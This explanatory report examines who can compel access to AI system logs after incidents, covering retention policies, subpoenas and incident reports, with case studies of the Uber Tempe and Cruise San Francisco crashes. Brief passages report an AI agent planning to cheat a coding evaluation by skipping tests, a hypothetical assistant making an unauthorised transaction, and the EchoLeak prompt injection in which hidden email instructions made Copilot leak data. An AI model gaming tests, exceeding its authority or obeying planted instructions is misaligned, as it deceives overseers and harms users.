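# Who can compel access to an AI system's logs after an incident

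## What the logs contain, who holds them and what compelling access involves

An AI system's log records what the system received, what it put out, which tools it used and when. After a system has caused harm, its log is often the best evidence of how the harm happened, and the company that built or ran the system usually holds it. Accident investigators, regulators, prosecutors and injured people can each force some companies to hand over some logs. What they get depends a good deal on who has the log and how soon someone asks for it.

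In an invented case, a care home uses an AI system to monitor its residents at night. The system reads sensors in the beds and pages a nurse when a resident seems to be in trouble. One night a resident falls at 02:10. The system pages no one, and she lies on the floor with a broken hip until the morning shift finds her. The home's own screen shows one line for that hour: "02:14, room 6, no action needed". The servers of the company that sold the system hold the sensor readings, the version of the model then running and the steps that led to that line. The company's first reply to her family is that the data are confidential.

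### What a log can contain

The line on the screen is an output, and it hardly narrows down the cause. A bed sensor may have failed. An update that week may have made the system less sensitive, or the home may have raised the alarm threshold after too many false alarms. The readings may also have been fine and the model's assessment of them wrong. Any of these would produce the same line, but different people would be to blame.

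*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer, which has the training data, traces the behaviour to tampered examples. The firm can use its own prompts and tool records to show that its transaction checks ran as configured. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the assistant behaved badly but cannot establish why.

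A fuller log would distinguish between the causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes such a log for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. The log would include the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, anything the agent read from outside, its tool calls and their results, its outputs, and timestamps and identifiers. The paper also recommends recording the exact model version. If a machine has sensors, its log also includes their readings, in this case the pressure on a mattress. The log of one agent run from start to finish is called a transcript.

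EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot give away confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories do not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These faults need different repairs, and to tell them apart an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

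That reasoning is the chain of thought, the text many models write before they answer or act. It can be very revealing, as when an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping the tests. But the chain of thought is imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

The model's reasoning is also the hardest part of the log to get from anyone except the developer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of the company's Claude models. Customers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, no text at all. They also get an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which Anthropic's servers decrypt when the conversation continues. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, with optional summaries and encrypted reasoning.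 In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding a 600-character string where the reasoning should have been in session logs that Anthropic's programming agent had saved to disk. A customer could therefore hand over every file it has and still not provide readable reasoning. An investigator might need the encrypted copy from the customer and the key from the developer.

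### Who holds it, and for how long

Several parties could each have part of the care home's log. The home is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and it knows its own alarm settings. The seller has the sensor readings and is a developer, a company that builds the model or system. If the seller rents a language model from an AI company, that company is also a developer and may have the prompts and the chain of thought. The paging service, a tool supplier, can show whether any page request reached it, but probably nothing else. The nurse, as the user, has a history of alerts on their phone. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Visibility into AI Agents* that whoever runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool supplier sees only the traffic to its own service.

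The cloud host, which rents out the computers, may also hold logs, so a demand sent to the model's developer can easily go to the wrong company. Anthropic tells customers who use its strongest models through Amazon's or Google's cloud that the retained data stay in that cloud. An answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's support forum, said that Microsoft kept prompts sent to OpenAI's models on its cloud for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not access them.

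Thirty days is a common retention period. OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs of business customers' traffic for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to prevent harm. Some features store data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30 days for programmers' traffic, but up to two years for exchanges that its classifiers flag as breaking its usage policy. A missed alarm in a care home breaks no usage policy, so the classifiers would not flag it for longer storage.

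Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer keeps nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted different policies on this in 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models, starting with those of June 2026, though it offers some eligible customers a temporary exemption. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for catching attacks that span many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) keeps zero data retention available. Automated checks run over content that stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's under a key that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic is also introducing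 an option for customer-held storage. These rules determine whom an accident investigator has to ask, though neither company designed them with investigators in mind. Under OpenAI's arrangement, an investigator would have to get the conversation itself from the customer.

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum of six months for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers have postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that even a six-month retention period may end before anyone notices an attack planted gradually in an agent's memory.

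### The conditions for access

An outsider can use a log only if four conditions are met. Someone must have created and kept the log, the person requesting it must have legal authority over whoever holds it, the holder must face consequences for refusing, and the recipient must be able to read what they receive and have grounds to trust it.

Some evidence is never logged. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the exact text a model was working from when it answered usually disappears after the request unless somebody has arranged to save it. A developer may also update or retire the model before an investigator can test it. When evidence has been saved, the preservation duty forbids destroying it once a legal claim or investigation is expected. In the care home case, the seller had reason to expect a claim as soon as it learned of the fall. The AI company behind the product may never have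 heard of the fall, and could have deleted its copy after a month without acting in bad faith.

Legal powers to compel access apply to particular companies and seldom cover the whole record. Under the AI Act, a national authority will be able to make a reasoned request for a high-risk system's automatically generated logs, and the provider (the Act's word for the developer) must give access "to the extent such logs are under their control". *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act sets no minimum content for the logs for nearly every high-risk use listed in its Annex III. For those uses, the authority has a right to the logs, but the company chooses how detailed they are.

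In US federal courts, the penalty for losing electronic evidence that a party had a duty to preserve depends on harm and intent. If the loss has hurt the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. The judge can impose heavy sanctions, such as dismissing the case or telling the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. Routine deletion that nobody had reason to stop would not meet that test.

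Agents' logs can be hard to trust. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and it recommends storage that allows additions but no changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs. Even unaltered logs from several companies can be hard to combine, because the companies' clocks may not match.

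### The legal instruments

The ways of getting a log differ mainly in how much choice the holder has. The holder has the most choice when access is voluntary, because the company decides whether to open its records, sets the terms and can stop sharing them.

An incident report is an account that the company must write for a public authority after certain events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. The EU's AI Act allows 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But SB 53 covers only a narrow set of incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and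 the care home's missed alarm would almost certainly not count. Within the law's requirements, the company decides what goes into the report, and it does not have to include the log.

A regulator's information request is a written demand to a company it supervises. The regulator can send one without a lawsuit and usually without a judge's approval.

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. Receiving one implies no wrongdoing, according to Portland State University's *What Is a Subpoena?*, but anyone who ignores it risks being held in contempt of court, which can mean paying compensation or, uncommonly, jail. A subpoena can also reach people outside the case, as California Courts' *Subpoena someone or something* explains, which matters when a cloud host or tool supplier has the missing records. Government bodies that issue subpoenas include the Office of Inspector General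 and the Department of Justice, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch's *Subpoena Policy Term Definition*. If the recipient refuses, an agency generally has to ask a court to enforce its subpoena.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. It normally begins only after somebody has sued, and it binds the parties to the suit. To get evidence from anyone else, a party needs a subpoena. In federal civil cases, the party can enforce the subpoena through a motion to compel or a request for contempt sanctions (Lender and Friedmann, *Subpoenas*).

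A search warrant leaves the holder the least choice. A judge grants one when police or prosecutors show good grounds to think evidence of a crime is in a particular place, and the warrant lets them take that evidence without the holder's agreement. For cloud data, they commonly serve the warrant on the company that stores it, whose staff extract the files.

### Withheld from whom?

When the seller in the care home case calls its data confidential, it could mean that it will withhold the data from an investigator, the family's lawyers or the press. People often confuse these. If the investigator gets nothing, nobody outside the company can check the cause. If the seller refuses only the family, the authorities may still understand the accident, but the injured woman cannot prove her claim. Instead of denying the family access, a court can issue a protective order, which limits who may see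 evidence handed over in a lawsuit and how they may use it. The family's lawyer and an expert could then read the log but not share it with anyone else.

Secrecy towards the public is easier to defend. One night's log also covers every other resident's bed. It may also contain trade secrets, which are commercially valuable because they are secret and which their owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Neither reason justifies much secrecy towards an investigator who must keep the material confidential. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones on request. Chan and colleagues would require a showing of compelling need before releasing records that identify individual users.

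### The questions for each case

The incidents and laws since 2018 give different answers to the same seven questions.

- Who may ask? It may be a regulator, a prosecutor, an injured person who has sued, or an accident board, a public body that investigates accidents to find causes and prevent repetition, without deciding liability.
- Of whom? A power over the developer may not extend to the cloud host or the tool supplier.
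- After what trigger? Some powers need a death or a filed lawsuit, others no more than a reasoned request.
- How fast? A right that takes three months to use is worth little against a log that lasts 30 days.
- What may the holder withhold, and who decides whether the reason is good enough?
- What does refusal cost? For a large company a modest fine may be cheaper than disclosure.
- Who sees the result: the investigator alone, the injured person as well, or everyone?

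## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: an accident board with legal powers

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to the public broadcaster BTPM (2018), it was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident board for transport, investigated alongside the local police. It obtained the car's logs and adopted its final report in November 2019.

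### What outsiders could tell

Within a day of the crash, the police chief, Sylvia Moir, who had seen video from the car's cameras, said the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). BTPM reported that other experts disagreed and thought the car's laser and radar sensors should have detected someone crossing an open road, even a dark one. Three days after the crash, the police still had no finding on whether the laser sensor, or lidar, had detected her, according to another Fortune article (2018).

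The video could not show why the car failed to stop. A sensor might have failed, the software might have discarded what working sensors detected, or the software might have registered the danger and been unable to brake. All of these would look the same on film. The video also made the road look darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who went to the road at the same hour could see considerably further than the video suggested.

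### The last six seconds

The log showed that the sensors had worked. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
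|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
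| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
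| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | The operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The changing classifications mattered because the system predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that this object was moving steadily across the road. When it classified the object as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, it predicted that the object would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

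Uber had also programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, before any emergency braking, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to react during that second, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. By then, hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

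By the time the car hit her, it had slowed by about 6 mph for a right turn planned at the next junction. An outside observer could easily have mistaken this for an attempt to stop. The investigators could not establish whether the gentle slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's log showed she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes before the crash. A camera facing her showed she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and records the police obtained from streaming companies helped establish that she had been playing a television show on her phone. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It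 named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

The investigators could check only some of Uber's data. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own recording modules, and their data on the car's motion matched Uber's. But those modules covered only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact and recorded nothing about how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the board relied on Uber for that. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports behind the final one, explains that Uber supplied a summary of the data and then, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor readings. The investigators built the timeline from the playback. The timeline reflects so badly on Uber's design that tampering seems unlikely, but the investigators could not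 have ruled it out using Volvo's records.

### The board's legal powers

Uber provided the data as a participant in the investigation. If it had refused, the board could have used its compulsory powers under title 49 of the US Code. Section 1131 of that title, *General authority*, covers highway accidents that "the Board selects". Under the board's rules, reproduced by FindLaw, it works with state or local authorities on these accidents.

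The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* provision, section 1134, lets investigators enter an accident site and do anything necessary to investigate the accident. They may inspect any record related to the investigation during reasonable hours, and may examine and test vehicles. The board alone decides how to run a test, who carries it out and who watches, so a manufacturer cannot insist on testing its own product. Congress added "including an electronic record" to the inspection power in October 2018, seven months after Herzberg's death.

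Section 1113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the board power to subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. If the recipient refuses, the board, like other agencies, has to go to court to enforce the subpoena. This takes time, and logs could be lost in the meantime if the holder's systems delete them on a schedule.

In May 2024, Congress added a power to section 1134 that comes closest to what an investigator of AI systems would need. The board may now require any recorded information pertinent to an accident from a transport operator, an equipment manufacturer, or the manufacturer's vendors, suppliers, subsidiaries and parent companies. It may also require, "without undue delay", whatever it needs to read and interpret that information, as well as design specifications and performance data for its own physics-based simulations. With a similar power over AI companies,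 an investigator could demand the encrypted copy of a model's reasoning from the customer and a readable version from the developer.

Section 1134 contains no exception for trade secrets. The law protects them after the board has received them. As worded before the 2024 amendments, section 1114 let the board disclose trade secret information only to another federal agency or a congressional committee that asked for it, to a court under an order preserving its confidentiality, or to the public where health and safety required it. The company normally had a chance to comment before publication but could not veto it.

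### Finding causes without assigning blame

The NTSB does not decide who is at fault. Its rules describe an investigation as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". Section 1154 of the U.S. Code forbids using any part of a board accident report in a civil action for damages arising from the accident.

The argument for this rule is that it encourages candour. The people who best understand why a system failed usually work for the company that built it. If their explanations could be used in a damages suit, the company's lawyers would have good reason to let them answer only the exact question asked. That would seriously hinder investigators, who cannot ask about a feature such as action suppression until somebody tells them it exists. Congress relied on similar reasoning in section 1114. The board must keep confidential any safety information that a company volunteers outside an accident investigation,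 if the board finds that disclosure would discourage others from doing the same.

Tempe gives this argument only limited support. Uber explained the one-second delay and its reasons for it, which must have been uncomfortable. But it knew that the board could subpoena its records, so the case does not show how much the protection from lawsuits contributed. The operator's account of her phone use was wrong despite that protection. The ban on using the report covers only civil actions for damages, and the police were investigating the same crash. An employee who might face prosecution has much less reason than the company to be frank.

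The objection is that the rule keeps evidence from victims. A bereaved family who sue cannot show the jury the board's finding of probable cause, even though the investigation was publicly funded. They have to establish the same facts again, with experts they pay for themselves, against a company that already understands its system and has explained it to the government.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) applies the ban to the report containing the board's determinations, including the probable cause. The ban does not cover the investigators' separate factual reports or the company's own log, which a family can request through discovery.

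Section 1154 makes voice and video recordings harder to get. Before allowing discovery of a recording, the judge must review it privately and find that the party seeking it could not have a fair trial without it, and must then issue a protective order. This rule could have applied to the film of the Uber operator, but not to the classifications in the table above, which are neither voice nor video. A family would therefore lose mainly the board's interpretation of the evidence, which matters because a self-driving car's log is difficult and expensive to interpret. But their lawyers could at least learn from the published factual reports which records to ask for.

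### The company as a participant

The NTSB also gets help from the companies it investigates. Under its party system, organisations with relevant technical knowledge join the investigation and lend it their staff. The parties in Tempe were Uber's self-driving unit, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department. An NTSB investigator chaired the group that examined the automation, and its other two members were the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior technical adviser from Volvo.

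Uber had one of the three places in the group examining its software. Without Uber's help, the board would have had to work out an unfamiliar, proprietary system from the outside. The danger is that a company in this position could steer investigators towards convenient explanations or leave out an inconvenient one. In Tempe, having Volvo present as well probably helped. Uber's system had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and Volvo simulated what would have happened with it on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

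Both companies supplied evidence that favoured their own products. Volvo's simulations assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the board that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Such claims are useful, but they deserve less weight than the log of what the car did. Although Uber had cooperated, the board criticised its "inadequate safety culture" and found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

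The arrangement broke down with Tesla that spring. On 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, its driver assistance system, crashed near Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the investigation and signed an agreement not to release investigative information on its own.

The NTSB and Tesla quarrelled over Tesla's release of crash information. According to a letter from the board's chairman to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive (NTSB, 2018), Tesla had already published crash data once when the two men spoke on 6 April. The chairman warned that the board usually removes parties that break the rules, and Musk said Tesla wanted to stay. Around 10 April Tesla put out another statement, which the chairman called incomplete and speculative about the cause. The board removed Tesla the next day.

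Tesla said it had left the investigation voluntarily. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, described the move as an attempt to pre-empt its removal, and noted that it left Tesla free to share information that could influence public opinion. In a press release reprinted by Torque News, the board justified the rule by saying that incomplete information leads people to wrong assumptions about the cause. The rule also limits the advantage of any company that holds the logs, since it can publish the parts that help it long before anyone else can check them against the rest.

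Tesla stood to lose early access to some of the investigators' findings, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018). Its legal obligations did not change. The board still expected Tesla to answer requests for data, as Auto Connected Car (2018) reported, and kept it as a party to two other investigations. The board lost the day-to-day help of Tesla's engineers, and although a subpoena can produce a file, it is a poor way to get someone to point out what matters in it. The board could accept that loss and enforce its agreement because it had legal powers to fall back on. By contrast, METR, the research organisation that investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026, depended on access that OpenAI chose to give.

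### What would have to exist outside transport

The NTSB's jurisdiction covers aviation, railways, roads, shipping and pipelines. The board may be able to investigate harm that any AI system causes in these sectors, but it could not investigate the care home's missed alarm. An accident board for AI in general, which some US bills propose, would need to define which accidents it covers, and that is much harder for software that companies use in almost every industry. A harmful decision by an AI system can also be harder to notice than a plane crash, because it may look like an ordinary mistake by the organisation using the system.

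Aviation has an even more basic advantage: the law requires aircraft to carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, so the evidence does not depend on what an airline finds useful to record. Uber's car produced such a full log largely because Uber was developing the system and used the recordings to improve it. A company selling a finished product might keep far less data.

Even a required recorder is of little use if it doesn't keep its recordings long enough. In 2024 the NTSB reported that recorders had overwritten the cockpit audio needed for 15 investigations since 2018, including that January's accident in which a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9. Congress then required 25-hour recorders on both existing and new aircraft. AI companies' 30-day retention periods are longer but may still be too short, because an AI system's error, unlike a plane crash,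 can go unnoticed for months.

Cockpit recorders are also a useful precedent for privacy. Under section 1114, the board may not publish the sound recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. A board that investigated AI systems could treat users' conversations the same way.

The NTSB also has its own engineers. It learned of the Tempe crash the next day and sent a team with specialists in vehicles, human performance and onboard recorders, as well as staff from its Office of Research and Engineering. When they had only a summary, they knew to ask Uber for a playback, and they knew to compare Uber's data with Volvo's. An AI board without such staff could still have to accept a developer's explanation of its own log, even if the board had every legal power described here.

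Finally, the board can keep its workload manageable by choosing the highway crashes that are likely to teach it something. The NTSB testified to the Senate that 36,560 people were killed on US roads in 2018, and it could not have spent 20 months on each death. Regulators deal with other problems. In November 2026, for instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

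An AI board would need the same freedom to choose which incidents to investigate, so it would not investigate most injured people's cases. Those people would still need a regulator or a court to obtain the log.

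## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco: mandatory incident reports

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street against the signal, throwing her into the next lane. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), then ran her over. The taxi stopped briefly, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. The first driver fled.

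The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report every crash of certain kinds, whereas an accident board chooses which crashes to investigate. Cruise had one day to report the San Francisco crash. It reported on time but did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### What the car recorded

Most of the public detail comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, examined how the company dealt with the authorities, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, but parts of Exponent's were blacked out as confidential business information.

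The car was travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit the woman, and Exponent thought an attentive human driver would probably have hit her too. The car then dragged her because its software wrongly registered a side impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting the spot as a stopping place. The car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph, until a mismatch in its wheel speeds made the software register a fault and stop the car.

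Exponent needed the log, Cruise's own software for displaying it and many conversations with Cruise's engineers to determine that the car had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. A video could show that the car had moved again, but not how it had classified the impact.

Cruise had a 14-second clip within minutes of the crash, but it ended before the dragging. In exchange for a copy, the police let Cruise take away the car, which held the full recording, instead of impounding it. Cruise's staff may not have known about the dragging at that point either, since the first company-wide message about it came at 3:45 a.m., from an engineer who had worked it out from technical data the car had sent. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, reached staff at 6:28 a.m. By the time Cruise met its regulators later that morning, more than 100 employees had been told about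 the dragging.

### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video at the meetings and wait for questions. At the NHTSA meeting, the presenter's internet connection kept failing. According to at least two participants, he also paused the video at the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA, although notes from the preparatory meeting show that the deputy general counsel considered it the "biggest issue candidly".

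The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met with Cruise an hour later. DMV officials maintained that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Nearly all the Cruise staff who attended said they had played the full version, though the connection had failed again. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not determine which account was correct.

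That afternoon, Cruise showed the video to city officials over a working connection. Someone from the fire department asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The officials watched the video as many as six times and learned from it that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise confirmed this but had not volunteered it to anyone.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian. A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the report and sent it for approval to colleagues, including lawyers who had heard about it. The revisions changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. In its next report, due ten days after the crash, Cruise repeated the account and said there were no updates. It corrected the account on 3 November,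 after GM pressed it to do so.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents but interviewed none of the regulators. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) pointed out that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Companies settle charges for many reasons, but that admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's finding.

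### The Standing General Order

Cruise's duty to report came from NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which the agency issued in June 2021. The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it and serves with it, as Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting Review* explains. These companies include vehicle and equipment makers, and operators such as Cruise. Individual drivers have no duty to report under the order.

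The order covers automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves, and Level 2 driver assistance, which a human driver has to supervise. At the time of the San Francisco crash, a company had to report any crash that caused injury or property damage if an automated driving system was in use in the 30 seconds before it. The threshold was higher for driver assistance, where reportable crashes included those in which someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian, an airbag deployed or the car had to be towed.

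NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its 2024 settlement with Cruise, sets out the deadlines then in force. The company had to file a first report within one calendar day of learning of the crash and an update on the tenth day. If it later learned something materially new, it had to file another update by the 15th of the following month.

The only fields on the form that a company may claim as confidential are the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS/ADS Technologies* (2023). The instructions for the narrative require "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some Cruise employees said they had understood this to mean only the collision, but the words "post-crash" make that reading very hard to defend.

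NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five calendar days to file the first report, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. They no longer have to report an automated vehicle's crash if it causes only minor damage, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). A crash involving driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports criticised that change in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* and argued that the agency should be strengthening the programme. The order's basic structure survived, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In May 2026, NHTSA asked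 the White House budget office to approve the reporting programme for three more years.

The longer deadline gives a company time to check its facts, which should make some first reports more accurate. It may not have helped here, because Cruise's engineers had presented a detailed analysis of the dragging to senior managers about two hours before the company filed its first report, and the second report, a week later, was no more accurate.

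### A company's account and the log

The order requires the company to write its own description of the crash. Even honest companies can describe the same crash differently, and NHTSA warns users of its published data that when several companies report one crash, their values sometimes differ. Before its meeting with Cruise, the agency asked what path the software had predicted for the pedestrian and whether the car could tell that she was trapped. Cruise could have answered these questions in its description, but NHTSA would have needed the log to check the answers.

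NHTSA can require more information than the narrative in a company's incident report. *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) describes the agency's broad authority to gather information on crashes, possible defects and compliance with the law. Under section 30166 of title 49 of the US Code, NHTSA can inspect and investigate, and can require any person to file reports or answer specific questions. A company that fails to comply faces a civil penalty, and each day of noncompliance counts as a separate violation.

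Cruise sent the video in response to a simple request at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour before filing the report that omitted the dragging. NHTSA found the omission by watching the video, according to the agency's statement in SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

On 16 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The inquiry now went well beyond the one crash. It started from four incidents, two of which NHTSA knew about only from social media. When NHTSA closed the case, it recorded that Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians in the records the company reviewed for the investigation. These included five collisions, but a duty to report crashes does not cover near misses.

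The California agencies also had to ask for the recording. On 5 October, the Public Utilities Commission, which permits companies to carry paying passengers, requested information including video and gave Cruise 14 days, all of which Cruise used. On 10 October, the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a version from six cameras, without the low front views that captured the impact and the later movement most clearly. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

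### The fines and the permit

Four authorities penalised Cruise.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of the permit to operate without a driver |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 fine, with the passenger permit still suspended |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty and two years of additional reporting |
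| US Attorney, Northern District of California | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The commission charged Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld the full facts, which Claims Journal (2024) reported as the maximum. Cruise had first offered $75,000. NHTSA's settlement requires Cruise to report regularly on where its cars drive, their traffic violations and changes to their software. Under the criminal agreement, prosecutors can take the charge to court if Cruise breaks the terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

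The fines total about $2.1 million, a modest sum for a General Motors subsidiary, and the first came more than eight months after the crash. They may deter other companies from filing false reports, but they came too late to help establish what had happened.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that this automatically suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. Within three days, it decided to stop driverless operations in all its markets, including those outside California. It then recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software, as Fortune (2024) reported, and corrected its account to NHTSA.

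Cruise had reacted very differently to the news that NHTSA was opening an investigation. Its staff planned to tell the agency that such investigations were "punitive" and harmful to a young industry's reputation, and neither its chief legal officer nor its head of government affairs attended the meeting about it. When the DMV was about to suspend the permit, Cruise's chief executive called the department's director to plead for another solution. The federal investigation, GM's pressure and the bad publicity must also have influenced what Cruise did next, but the timing suggests that the suspension mattered far more than the prospect of a fine.

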